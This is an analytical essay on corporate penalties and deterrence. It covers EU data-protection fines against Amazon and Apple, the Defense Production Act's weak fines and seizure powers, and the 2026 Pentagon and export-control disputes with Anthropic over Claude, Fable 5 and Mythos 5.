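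Amazon lost its first appeal in March 2025 but won its second a year later. The appeal court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but annulled the fine because the CNPD had not shown that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and had not considered whether another measure would be more suitable. The requirement to prove fault came from EU court rulings of December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision. Nearly five years after the fine, Amazon had paid nothing. In an August 2026 interview covered by RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), the CNPD's president said the authority was preparing a new decision but could not say when it would come.

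By a hearing in January 2026, Amazon had begun asking users for consent, and the CNPD considered the new arrangement lawful. Paperjam's *€746m fine CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026) reported that the court therefore treated the order and its daily penalty as moot. The CNPD (2026) presents this as proof that its main action had worked.

The CNPD may be right, but Amazon made the change while it did not have to pay either penalty. Perhaps it expected to lose and wanted to avoid a large bill later. It may also have noticed penalties against other companies, such as the €310 million fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on LinkedIn in October 2024 for relying on the same legal argument (PPC Land, *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator*, 2026). The annulment did not reverse the change.

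### The companies that never appear

When the Commission fined Apple in 2025, it closed another investigation into the company without a fine, because Apple had redesigned its browser choice screen and made default settings easier to change. The threat of a fine may have worked in that case, but a count of fines would leave it out. Companies that comply before anyone investigates them are even harder to identify.

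Suppose 100 companies receive an order backed by a large fine. Ninety obey because they decide that disobedience isn't worth the risk. The other ten have more to gain, so they disobey and pay the fine, and six of them later disobey another order. A researcher who studied only the fined companies would conclude that the fine failed six times out of ten, although 90% of the companies had obeyed the first order. A researcher could just as easily overestimate the fine's effect by crediting it for all ninety, since some of them might have obeyed without it and the enforcement records could not show how many.

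Comparisons between companies or industries are also hard to interpret, because officials impose more fines where they find more violations. Fines and violations can therefore rise together even if each fine deters. There is also no good count of violations. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the Texas Law Review, points out that the US government does not measure rates of corporate crime. The study had to use substitutes such as complaints, which can rise because people complain more often.

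Before-and-after comparisons have problems too. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares EU and non-EU visitors to 1,104 websites over 83 weeks to see whether traffic changed after one highly publicised fine. But the GDPR was already affecting traffic before the fine, so according to the study, its estimate may just reflect that earlier trend continuing.

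### A cost of doing business?

Many critics regard fines on large companies as just another business expense. Stanford GSB's *When "Good" Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* describes a theoretical model, by researchers including Admati and Atkinson, in which a company treats low fines this way. The company responds to penalties by adjusting its managers' incentives to maximise profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) argues that such changes in pay often weaken deterrence and may cancel it completely. For example, a board could reward managers for taking profitable risks despite the fines.

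*Profitable Misconduct* (2026) adds reasons why governments may fail to impose a sufficient penalty. Politicians may protect companies they consider important, and a rich company can make enforcement too expensive for a poorer government. Data from the Texas Law Review study support part of this argument. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders, but their fines were smaller relative to their assets and revenue.

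Fines may still work when regulators repeat them or combine them with other measures. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) found that, on average over the study period, 35% of websites in Denmark let visitors reject tracking cookies, compared with 24% in France and 5% in Lithuania. France's regulator, the CNIL, had imposed €645 million in cookie-related fines across 43 cases, the highest total of any country. The study concludes that regulators' activity measurably affects compliance, but it does not fully account for other national differences, such as attitudes to privacy.

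A CNIL official has said that repeated fines are starting to hurt technology companies and that large platforms are visibly changing their behaviour, according to MLex. The official has an obvious interest in saying so, and the CNIL's 2020 guidelines on how companies should let users refuse cookies may explain part of the change. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a separate study of online tracking, which found that a privacy law without active regulators has almost the same effect as no law, most clearly in Brazil.

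These readings are compatible, because a company might ignore an occasional small fine but comply when a regulator keeps pressing a specific demand. The technology cases are consistent with this but cannot prove it. Apple changed its terms around the deadline for daily penalties, while Facebook's much larger one-off payment did not end its dispute with the FTC.

Regulators rarely impose fines near the legal maximum, so the existing data cannot show how a company would respond to a fine large enough to outweigh its gain from disobeying. The data also cannot reliably separate the effect of a fine from that of an order, since regulators usually impose the two together. A regulator could test this by giving similar companies the same order and choosing at random which of them would also face a fine, much as Gneezy and Rustichini did with day-care centres. But there are too few leading AI companies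 for such an experiment to reveal much.

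## Fines, prison and seizure under US defence production law

US defence production law sets a much smaller fine than the European laws under which regulators fined Apple and Amazon. A company that wilfully refuses an order under the Defense Production Act faces a fine of at most $10,000 under the Act itself, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. But the government can also seek prison terms for executives and an injunction against the company, and a related statute lets it seize a plant.

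Agencies use the Act constantly. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) cites an official count of more than 2.5 million priority contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day. But most defence suppliers want the government's business, so the count is weak evidence of how a company would respond to an order it objected to.

### What the Act can compel

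Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I contains its main powers to compel companies. The president can give a government order priority, which means the company must perform it before its other work, and can force a company to accept a contract. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who receives them and on what conditions.

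Priority could require an AI company to supply an existing model to the Pentagon before other customers. Compelled acceptance could force a developer to take the Pentagon as a customer. Allocation could reserve some of a cloud company's chips for defence work.

Officials use the priority power every day, but courts have hardly tested the other powers. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, who found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. An order dividing scarce AI chips between the Pentagon and commercial customers would resemble copper rationing. It is harder to find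 a precedent for making a developer supply a model on terms it rejects.

Title VII of the Act lets the government demand information. The Biden administration used it in an executive order, since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. These reports help officials oversee a model but do not let them run it.

### How a rated order would work

A rated order is a contract or order that US law requires a company to perform ahead of its other work. Under the Commerce Department's priorities regulation, it carries a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the order is for national defence. Most rated orders are rated DO, but those for the most urgent programmes are rated DX and take precedence. A company generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give reasons if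 it rejects one.

Suppose the Pentagon places a DO-rated order with a cloud company for the use of 10,000 GPUs for 90 days. The company cannot reject the order merely because it has promised those GPUs to commercial customers. If it cannot free them in time, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also pass the rating on to any suppliers it needs for the job. Likewise, an AI developer that received a rated order and rents its chips would have to pass the rating on to its cloud provider.

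The government pays for what it orders, and Section 707 of the Act protects the company from claims by the customers it displaces. Suppose filling the order would cost the cloud company $20 million in lost profit and, without this protection, another $80 million in damages for breach of contract. With the protection, the company gains $20 million by refusing, rather than $100 million. If the chance of a sanction is 25% and the company has nothing else to lose, the smallest fine that would deter refusal falls from $400 million to $80 million, which is still 8,000 times the fine in the Act.

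The regulation also lets companies reject some rated orders, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the company does not supply the item or perform the service ordered. It may also reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A developer could use this last ground to reject an order for an unreleased model, and perhaps for a cluster of chips that it uses only to train its own models.

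A company that rejects an order on a valid ground commits no offence. To get an unreleased model, officials would probably need a direction from the Commerce Department as well as a rated order. The company could then argue that the direction exceeds what the Act allows.

### The penalty for wilful refusal

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, anyone who wilfully fails to do what a Title I order requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. There is no civil or daily penalty, so the government has to prosecute and prove that the refusal was wilful. In federal criminal law, that usually means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A company that openly defied an order could not plausibly deny knowing about it, but it could argue that it honestly believed the order was invalid.

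Agencies' rules extend liability beyond the company that received the order. A typical example is the rule from FEMA, the emergency-management agency, in eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies*. It prohibits anyone from soliciting, permitting or conspiring in a violation, so an executive who told engineers to ignore an order could be personally liable. It also prohibits suppliers from delivering an item if they have reason to believe the recipient will use it in a violation. If a similar rule covered an allocation of AI chips, a chipmaker might have to stop supplying a cloud company that was defying the allocation.

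Under the same rules, the government can ask a court for an injunction, and the penalties for disobeying one can far exceed $10,000.

Congress has not changed the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine limit since 1950, but a later statute has raised the actual maximum. Section 3571 of Title 18, the general federal law on criminal fines, sets higher limits that apply unless the law creating an offence specifically exempts it. The Act's penalty section contains no such exemption. Refusing an order is a Class A misdemeanour because the maximum prison term is one year, and Section 3571 allows fines for such offences of up to $200,000 for an organisation and $100,000 for an individual. The limit rises to twice the gross gain from the offence, or twice the gross loss to other people, if either is larger.

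The Selective Service Act, the 1948 law on military conscription, also lets the government place compulsory orders with industry. Its penalties are heavier, with fines of up to $50,000 and three years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2025). Refusing an order under that Act is a felony, and Section 3571 sets higher maximum fines for felonies.

| Offence | Fine in the statute itself | Limit for an organisation under Section 3571 | Limit for an individual under Section 3571 | Maximum prison term |
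|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act | $10,000 | $200,000, or twice the gain or loss | $100,000, or twice the gain or loss | One year |
| Refusing an order under the Selective Service Act | $50,000 | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | Three years |

Prosecutors seeking a fine of twice the gain or loss must prove the amount. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum for a substantial criminal fine. Section 3571 also rules out fines based on gain or loss where calculating them would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

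The gain from refusing a compute order may be fairly easy to prove, because the company's accounts would show what it earned from the chips it kept. But a developer that refuses the Pentagon access to a model loses a paying customer and may gain no money. Prosecutors could point instead to what the government spent on a substitute, but they would have to persuade the court that the government counts as a "person" who suffered a loss. If they failed, the maximum fine would stay at $200,000, about a minute and a half of Anthropic's recent revenue.

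Even a fine of twice the gain may not deter a company. Suppose a cloud company would gain $100 million by refusing a compute order, making its maximum fine $200 million. If it expects a 25% chance of paying that fine, its expected cost is $50 million, so it still profits by refusing. If refusing causes no other losses, a fine of twice the gain deters the company only when the chance of paying it is above 50%. A lower chance is enough when the company has high costs, because Section 3571 bases the maximum fine on gross gain. If the company spent $60 million to earn the $100 million, its net gain was $40 million, and a $200 million fine would deter it at any chance above 20%.

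The threat of up to a year in prison may matter more to executives than any of these fines, but only if they expect a prosecution. The Justice Department used this penalty section during the pandemic, for example to charge a Long Island retailer in April 2020 with hoarding protective equipment. But that case concerned the Act's ban on hoarding, so it is weak evidence of how prosecutors or juries would treat a large company that refused an order and publicly explained why.

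### Seizing a plant

The original Defense Production Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act still allows seizure. If a company refuses to fill a compulsory order under that section, the president can immediately take possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it. The government must pay fair compensation.

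Section 18 is narrower than Title I because it applies mainly to articles and materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy for the exclusive use of the armed forces. AI chips for a military data centre would fit that description better than online access to a model, which looks more like a service.

In April 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered officials to take over the Chicago operations of the retailer Montgomery Ward, which had defied the National War Labor Board in a union dispute. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to cooperate or leave, so two soldiers carried him out of his office. The government returned the business about two weeks later, but the dispute continued, and in December Roosevelt had the Army seize Montgomery Ward properties in several cities.

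A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the president had no authority for the December seizure, but the Army kept the properties while the government appealed. An appeals court reversed the ruling in June. The Supreme Court never decided the case, because the Army returned the properties after the war ended. Seizure therefore gave the government immediate control that lasted through months of litigation, but it did not make Avery cooperate.

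President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel industry failed much faster. On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due, Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and the majority held that the president could not authorise it himself. The strike then went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks.

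Truman's government told the Court that both the Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act, which then still included a requisition power, allowed seizures under certain conditions. It admitted that it had not met those conditions, and called the Defense Production Act's procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. A president who seized a data centre today before the company had refused an order under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act would risk losing in court, as Truman did.

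The steel seizure also depended on the companies' own managers. The Commerce Secretary appointed the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government, and the employees would have kept making steel as before. A data centre also needs skilled staff, but whether the government could manage without the owner's staff depends on what it wants to use the data centre for.

If officials want compute, seizure could work after some delay. They would get the chips, the cooling and the power connection, and engineers from a national laboratory or a rival company could wipe the machines and install new software. Some of the chips might sit idle for weeks while the new staff learned the system. The government could then train or run its own models, or any model with publicly available weights.

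Seizing a developer's machines might not give officials the use of the model they want. The developer could have encrypted the weights on those machines and kept the keys elsewhere. It could also delete the weights before the government arrived and keep using a copy in another country. If officials did obtain usable weights, they would still need people who knew how to run the model at scale. Without the developer improving it, their version could fall behind within months.

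Ownership is a further obstacle, because section 18 allows the government to seize facilities that belong to the company that refused the order. A developer that rents all its compute may have no data centre to seize, and the cloud company that owns the building has not refused an order. The government could place a separate order with the cloud company, but that company might obey by supplying chips, which would not help the government get the model.

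### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon originally accepted those limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum requiring all the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions.

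On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI for classified work as well.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) report in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that Amodei supported the use of military AI in lawful foreign intelligence and in partially autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security customers with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. The remaining dispute was over mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without adequate human oversight.

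Anthropic refused. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted its defence business, but did not issue an order under the Act. On the same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Lee and colleagues point out that these terms are very close to the limits Anthropic had insisted on. They suggest that the Pentagon's real objection may have been to a supplier keeping independent control over military use of the model.

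Whether the Act would have supported an order depends on what the order demanded. Rozenshtein considers the government's case strongest for priority access to Claude on Anthropic's ordinary terms, since agencies already use rated orders for software and IT services. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude on those terms, so such an order would not have resolved the dispute.

An order for Claude without the contractual restrictions is a closer question. The government could argue that the model's weights would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. It could also rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy is part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without those restrictions. On that view, the order would be for a new product, and the Act would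 have to authorise that. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side has a decisive argument but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

The government's case is weakest for an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. Lee and colleagues argue that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a different system with less predictable behaviour. If they are right, retraining looks much more like making a new product than changing a contract. Claude Gov weakens this point somewhat, because it shows that Anthropic adapts its models for government customers. Still, adapting a model voluntarily is different from being forced to remove limits the company considers essential.

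Agencies such as FEMA have said that the Act can compel companies to make products they do not normally make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports Baker's position, because it makes judges sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. But the government could argue that retraining falls within the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology.

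Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers. The government would start from a stronger position against an AI company because the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion. The company could also argue that training a model involves expressive choices, and that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

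This uncertainty can help the government as much as the company. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get results through consultation. But in February 2026 the threat did not make Anthropic give way. No order followed, so nobody had to decide whether to break the law, and the episode cannot show whether the Act's penalties would have been enough. It does show that a company may accept a large commercial risk to keep control over how customers use its model, and a $10,000 fine would not deter such a company.

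### An expiring Act and a proposed replacement

Title I and its penalties are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and identifies two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The president signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

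The same law funds the federal government until 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap funding bill and that lawmakers expected one lasting until February or March. Congress could extend the Act in that bill, as it did in September, but it would have to do so explicitly, because funding an agency does not revive an expired power.

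If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though Ramish and colleagues think they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones. Work under existing contracts continues, and Section 707 still protects against customers' claims. Only a few sections survive a lapse, and the one that penalises wilful refusal is not among them.

A general federal law preserves liability for offences committed before a temporary statute expired, so prosecutors could still charge a company that refused an order on 10 December. The outcome is less clear if a company stopped performing an existing rated order on 12 December. The company would still have to perform the contract, but the criminal penalty for refusing would have expired. The government could presumably still sue for breach of contract.

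A company could also delay its response until after the Act expires. If it received a DO order on 1 December 2026, it would have 15 working days to respond, until 22 December, which is eleven days after the Act is due to expire. The company could then argue that the order had lapsed before it accepted, so it had no existing obligation to perform.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the fine in its penalty section from $10,000 to $100,000. This would probably not change the maximum fine in practice, because Section 3571 already allows $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. The bill would also keep the one-year prison term. To make the fine matter to a large AI company, Congress would have to add a daily penalty or set a much higher limit.

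The bill would also restrict when the president can use Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reads it as confining Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The restriction may be narrower, because the bill places it in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A president could therefore argue that it applies to rationing AI chips across the economy, but not to a single rated order for the use of a model. Even where the restriction applies, it may not be much of an obstacle, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

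Other changes would affect AI companies more directly. The bill would limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, so the government could not ration compute indefinitely. It would also let officials waive their own regulations to buy critical technologies faster. If the bill's definition of those technologies covers AI models, officials could waive the rules that now let a developer reject an order for a product it does not sell. The developer would then have to argue that the Act itself does not authorise the order.

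The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. A June document from the House Rules Committee (2026) contains much of the same Title I text, apparently as an amendment to the annual defence bill, so the bill's supporters may have sought another route through Congress.

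## Export-control penalties and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Under the Defense Production Act, a company that refuses an order faces a fine it would barely notice. Export-control law carries much harsher penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for executives and exclusion from foreign markets for the company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic take two models offline within hours.

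Export controls are rules about what companies may send abroad and to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

### The penalties

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls makes it unlawful to violate the Act, its regulations or an order, or to approve or help with a violation. Commerce can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The adjusted figure is $374,474, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It did not rise in 2026, because the autumn 2025 government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed, as Vought (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

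Civil penalties do not require proof of intent, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million, though Section 3571, the general law on criminal fines, can raise it to twice the gross gain or loss. An individual also faces up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for refusing a rated order. A convicted company can forfeit the proceeds of the violation, the property it used, and the exported technology. For an AI developer, that could conceivably include servers and model weights. But forfeiture applies only to controls imposed under one section of the Act, and Commerce relied partly on a different section in June, so Anthropic could have contested a forfeiture.

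Commerce can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting controlled items. After a criminal conviction, the bar can last ten years and extend to affiliated companies. The effect on an AI developer would depend on whether serving a model to a customer abroad counts as an export. If it does, the bar could end the developer's foreign sales of controlled models. If it doesn't, the bar would mainly stop the developer from putting controlled weights on foreign servers or showing them to foreign staff.

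Civil penalties take time because the company has a right to a hearing on the record first. Commerce can act faster with a temporary denial order, which blocks a company's exports when Commerce believes a violation is imminent. Its regulations allow it to issue one for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first.

### How a letter creates a duty overnight

An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Exporting the item without a licence is then a violation, even if other companies may still export similar items. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments, and it can keep the letter confidential. It also does not need agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee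 in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through such a review.

BIS had mostly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, including some Nvidia products, to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the letters usually concern particular buyers and often precede a broader public rule.

A licence requirement can apply even if nothing leaves the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a developer in San Francisco shows controlled model weights to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not treat US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

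### The June 2026 order

Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking capabilities. On 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use for hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval for the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

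Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then reportedly found a way around the safeguards. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who likewise said the administration had tried and failed to get a pause. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

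Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Lutnick said the requirement would last "until further notice", according to Bloomberg, which obtained the letter. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

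Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, while saying publicly that it disagreed with the order. Its other models stayed online.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and legal authority he had relied on, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

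Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

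By then, Anthropic had made several concessions. It had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, diverted some routine coding work to an older model. It had also promised the government access to future models before release, information about misuse, and resources for joint research, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The restriction order therefore helped officials obtain what they would otherwise have needed an access order to demand, and no statute obviously authorized such an order.

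### Counting violations

If Anthropic had ignored the letter and kept both models online for the same nineteen days, its maximum civil fine would have depended mostly on what counted as one violation. The numbers of customers, users and sessions below are invented.

| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum at $374,474 each |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal as a whole | 1 | $374,474 |
| Each day of refusal | 19 | $7.1 million |
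| Each foreign business customer | 5,000 | $1.9 billion |
| Each foreign user | 10 million | $3.7 trillion |
| Each session by a foreign user | 100 million | $37 trillion |

The smallest figure is about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the largest exceeds the annual output of the US economy. The alternative limit, twice the transaction's value, exceeds $374,474 only for transactions worth more than $187,237, so it would rarely matter for individual subscribers. For a customer that paid $1 million for access, the limit would be $2 million.

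The statute's wording favours counting each export as a violation over treating the refusal as a single violation. The fine applies to "each violation", and the alternative limit refers to the transaction behind the violation, which suggests each unlawful transaction counts separately. Lutnick's letter also required a licence before any export. A daily count has less support because the export statute, unlike natural gas law, has no clause making each day a separate violation.

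But one transaction can cover many items. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle BIS charges that it had supplied the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. BIS counted 429 violations involving more than 7 million drives. Because of the settlement, no court reviewed that count. By analogy, an AI developer's contract with a business might count as one transaction however many employees used the model.

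The government could more easily count every session as a violation if each of the model's answers were an export. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could qualify as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to carry out cyberattacks. Even then, it may be unclear whether the developer or the user exported the answer, a problem raised in a separate Just Security article on AI outputs. And Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. The government would therefore struggle to justify the trillion-dollar figures, and Commerce would have little reason to seek a fine that no company could pay.

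If the two models earned $20 million a day after costs, keeping them online for nineteen days would be worth $380 million. At a 25% chance of a sanction, and with no other losses, the fine would have to exceed $1.52 billion to deter a refusal. That would take 4,060 violations at the flat maximum, which a court could plausibly reach by counting each foreign business customer as a violation. If the court instead treated the refusal as one violation, the civil fine would be far too small to deter it.

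The separate fine for each violation also helps explain why Anthropic shut out its American users, whom the letter did not cover. A hasty nationality check would have let some foreigners through, and the company could have owed a fine for each of them even if it had tried to obey. If 1,000 foreign customers had got past the check, the maximum fine would have been $374 million. According to Mondaq, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data might let it obey a similar order without shutting out Americans.

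### Is remote use of a model an export?

All these counts depend on treating a foreigner's access to a model as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

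The deemed-export rule does not clearly help the government either, because it applies only when a company releases technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to a technology does not count as a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' capabilities this way. If answers can transfer a model's capabilities, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.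 The comparison with software is reasonable, but distillation may be much easier to do at scale, and a court could give weight to that.

Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

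Even if remote access is an export, Lutnick may have lacked grounds for such a broad order. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction based on that concern. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before, and the four members of Congress asked whether officials had skipped the consultation and public notice it requires.

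The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Even if Anthropic was right about its customers, it might therefore have broken the law by letting a foreign researcher keep working on the model.

No court ruled on any of this before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

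### Why Anthropic obeyed

Anthropic refused when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5, but complied within hours of receiving the letter, which meant that keeping the model online might now be a crime. The company's view of the risk had not changed, since it said that same evening that the order was a mistake.

The threat of prison probably mattered more than the fines. Lutnick had addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so Amodei could not later claim ignorance of it. An executive who kept the models online might have escaped conviction by persuading a jury that the order seemed invalid, but could have tested that defence only after being charged. With a possible 20-year sentence, even a 2% chance of conviction would worry most people, and an executive would have gained little personally from nineteen more days of sales.

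Obeying also cost Anthropic fairly little. It kept selling its other models, called the order a misunderstanding, and expected to restore access soon. If the affected models earned $20 million a day, a week offline would cost $140 million. Openly fighting the order could have put far more at risk. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion. If a criminal investigation had cut that valuation by 1%, its shareholders would have lost over $9 billion.

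Anthropic could have complied with the letter and sued, as it did when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, but it chose to negotiate. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, filed the first known lawsuit over the letter. As a customer, Legion faced no penalty under the letter and had no export licence to negotiate.

Penalties may not fully explain why Anthropic complied. Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, so defying the first such order would have been awkward. Anthropic's refusal in February to let the Pentagon use its model in ways the company considered wrong also suggests that the content of a demand matters. The June order only required Anthropic to stop offering two products, and a company might do that under a threat that would not make it permit uses it considers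 wrong.

### The threat behind voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a Just Security analysis points out that it cites no statute that would allow one. A developer can therefore skip the review without breaking the law or owing a fine.

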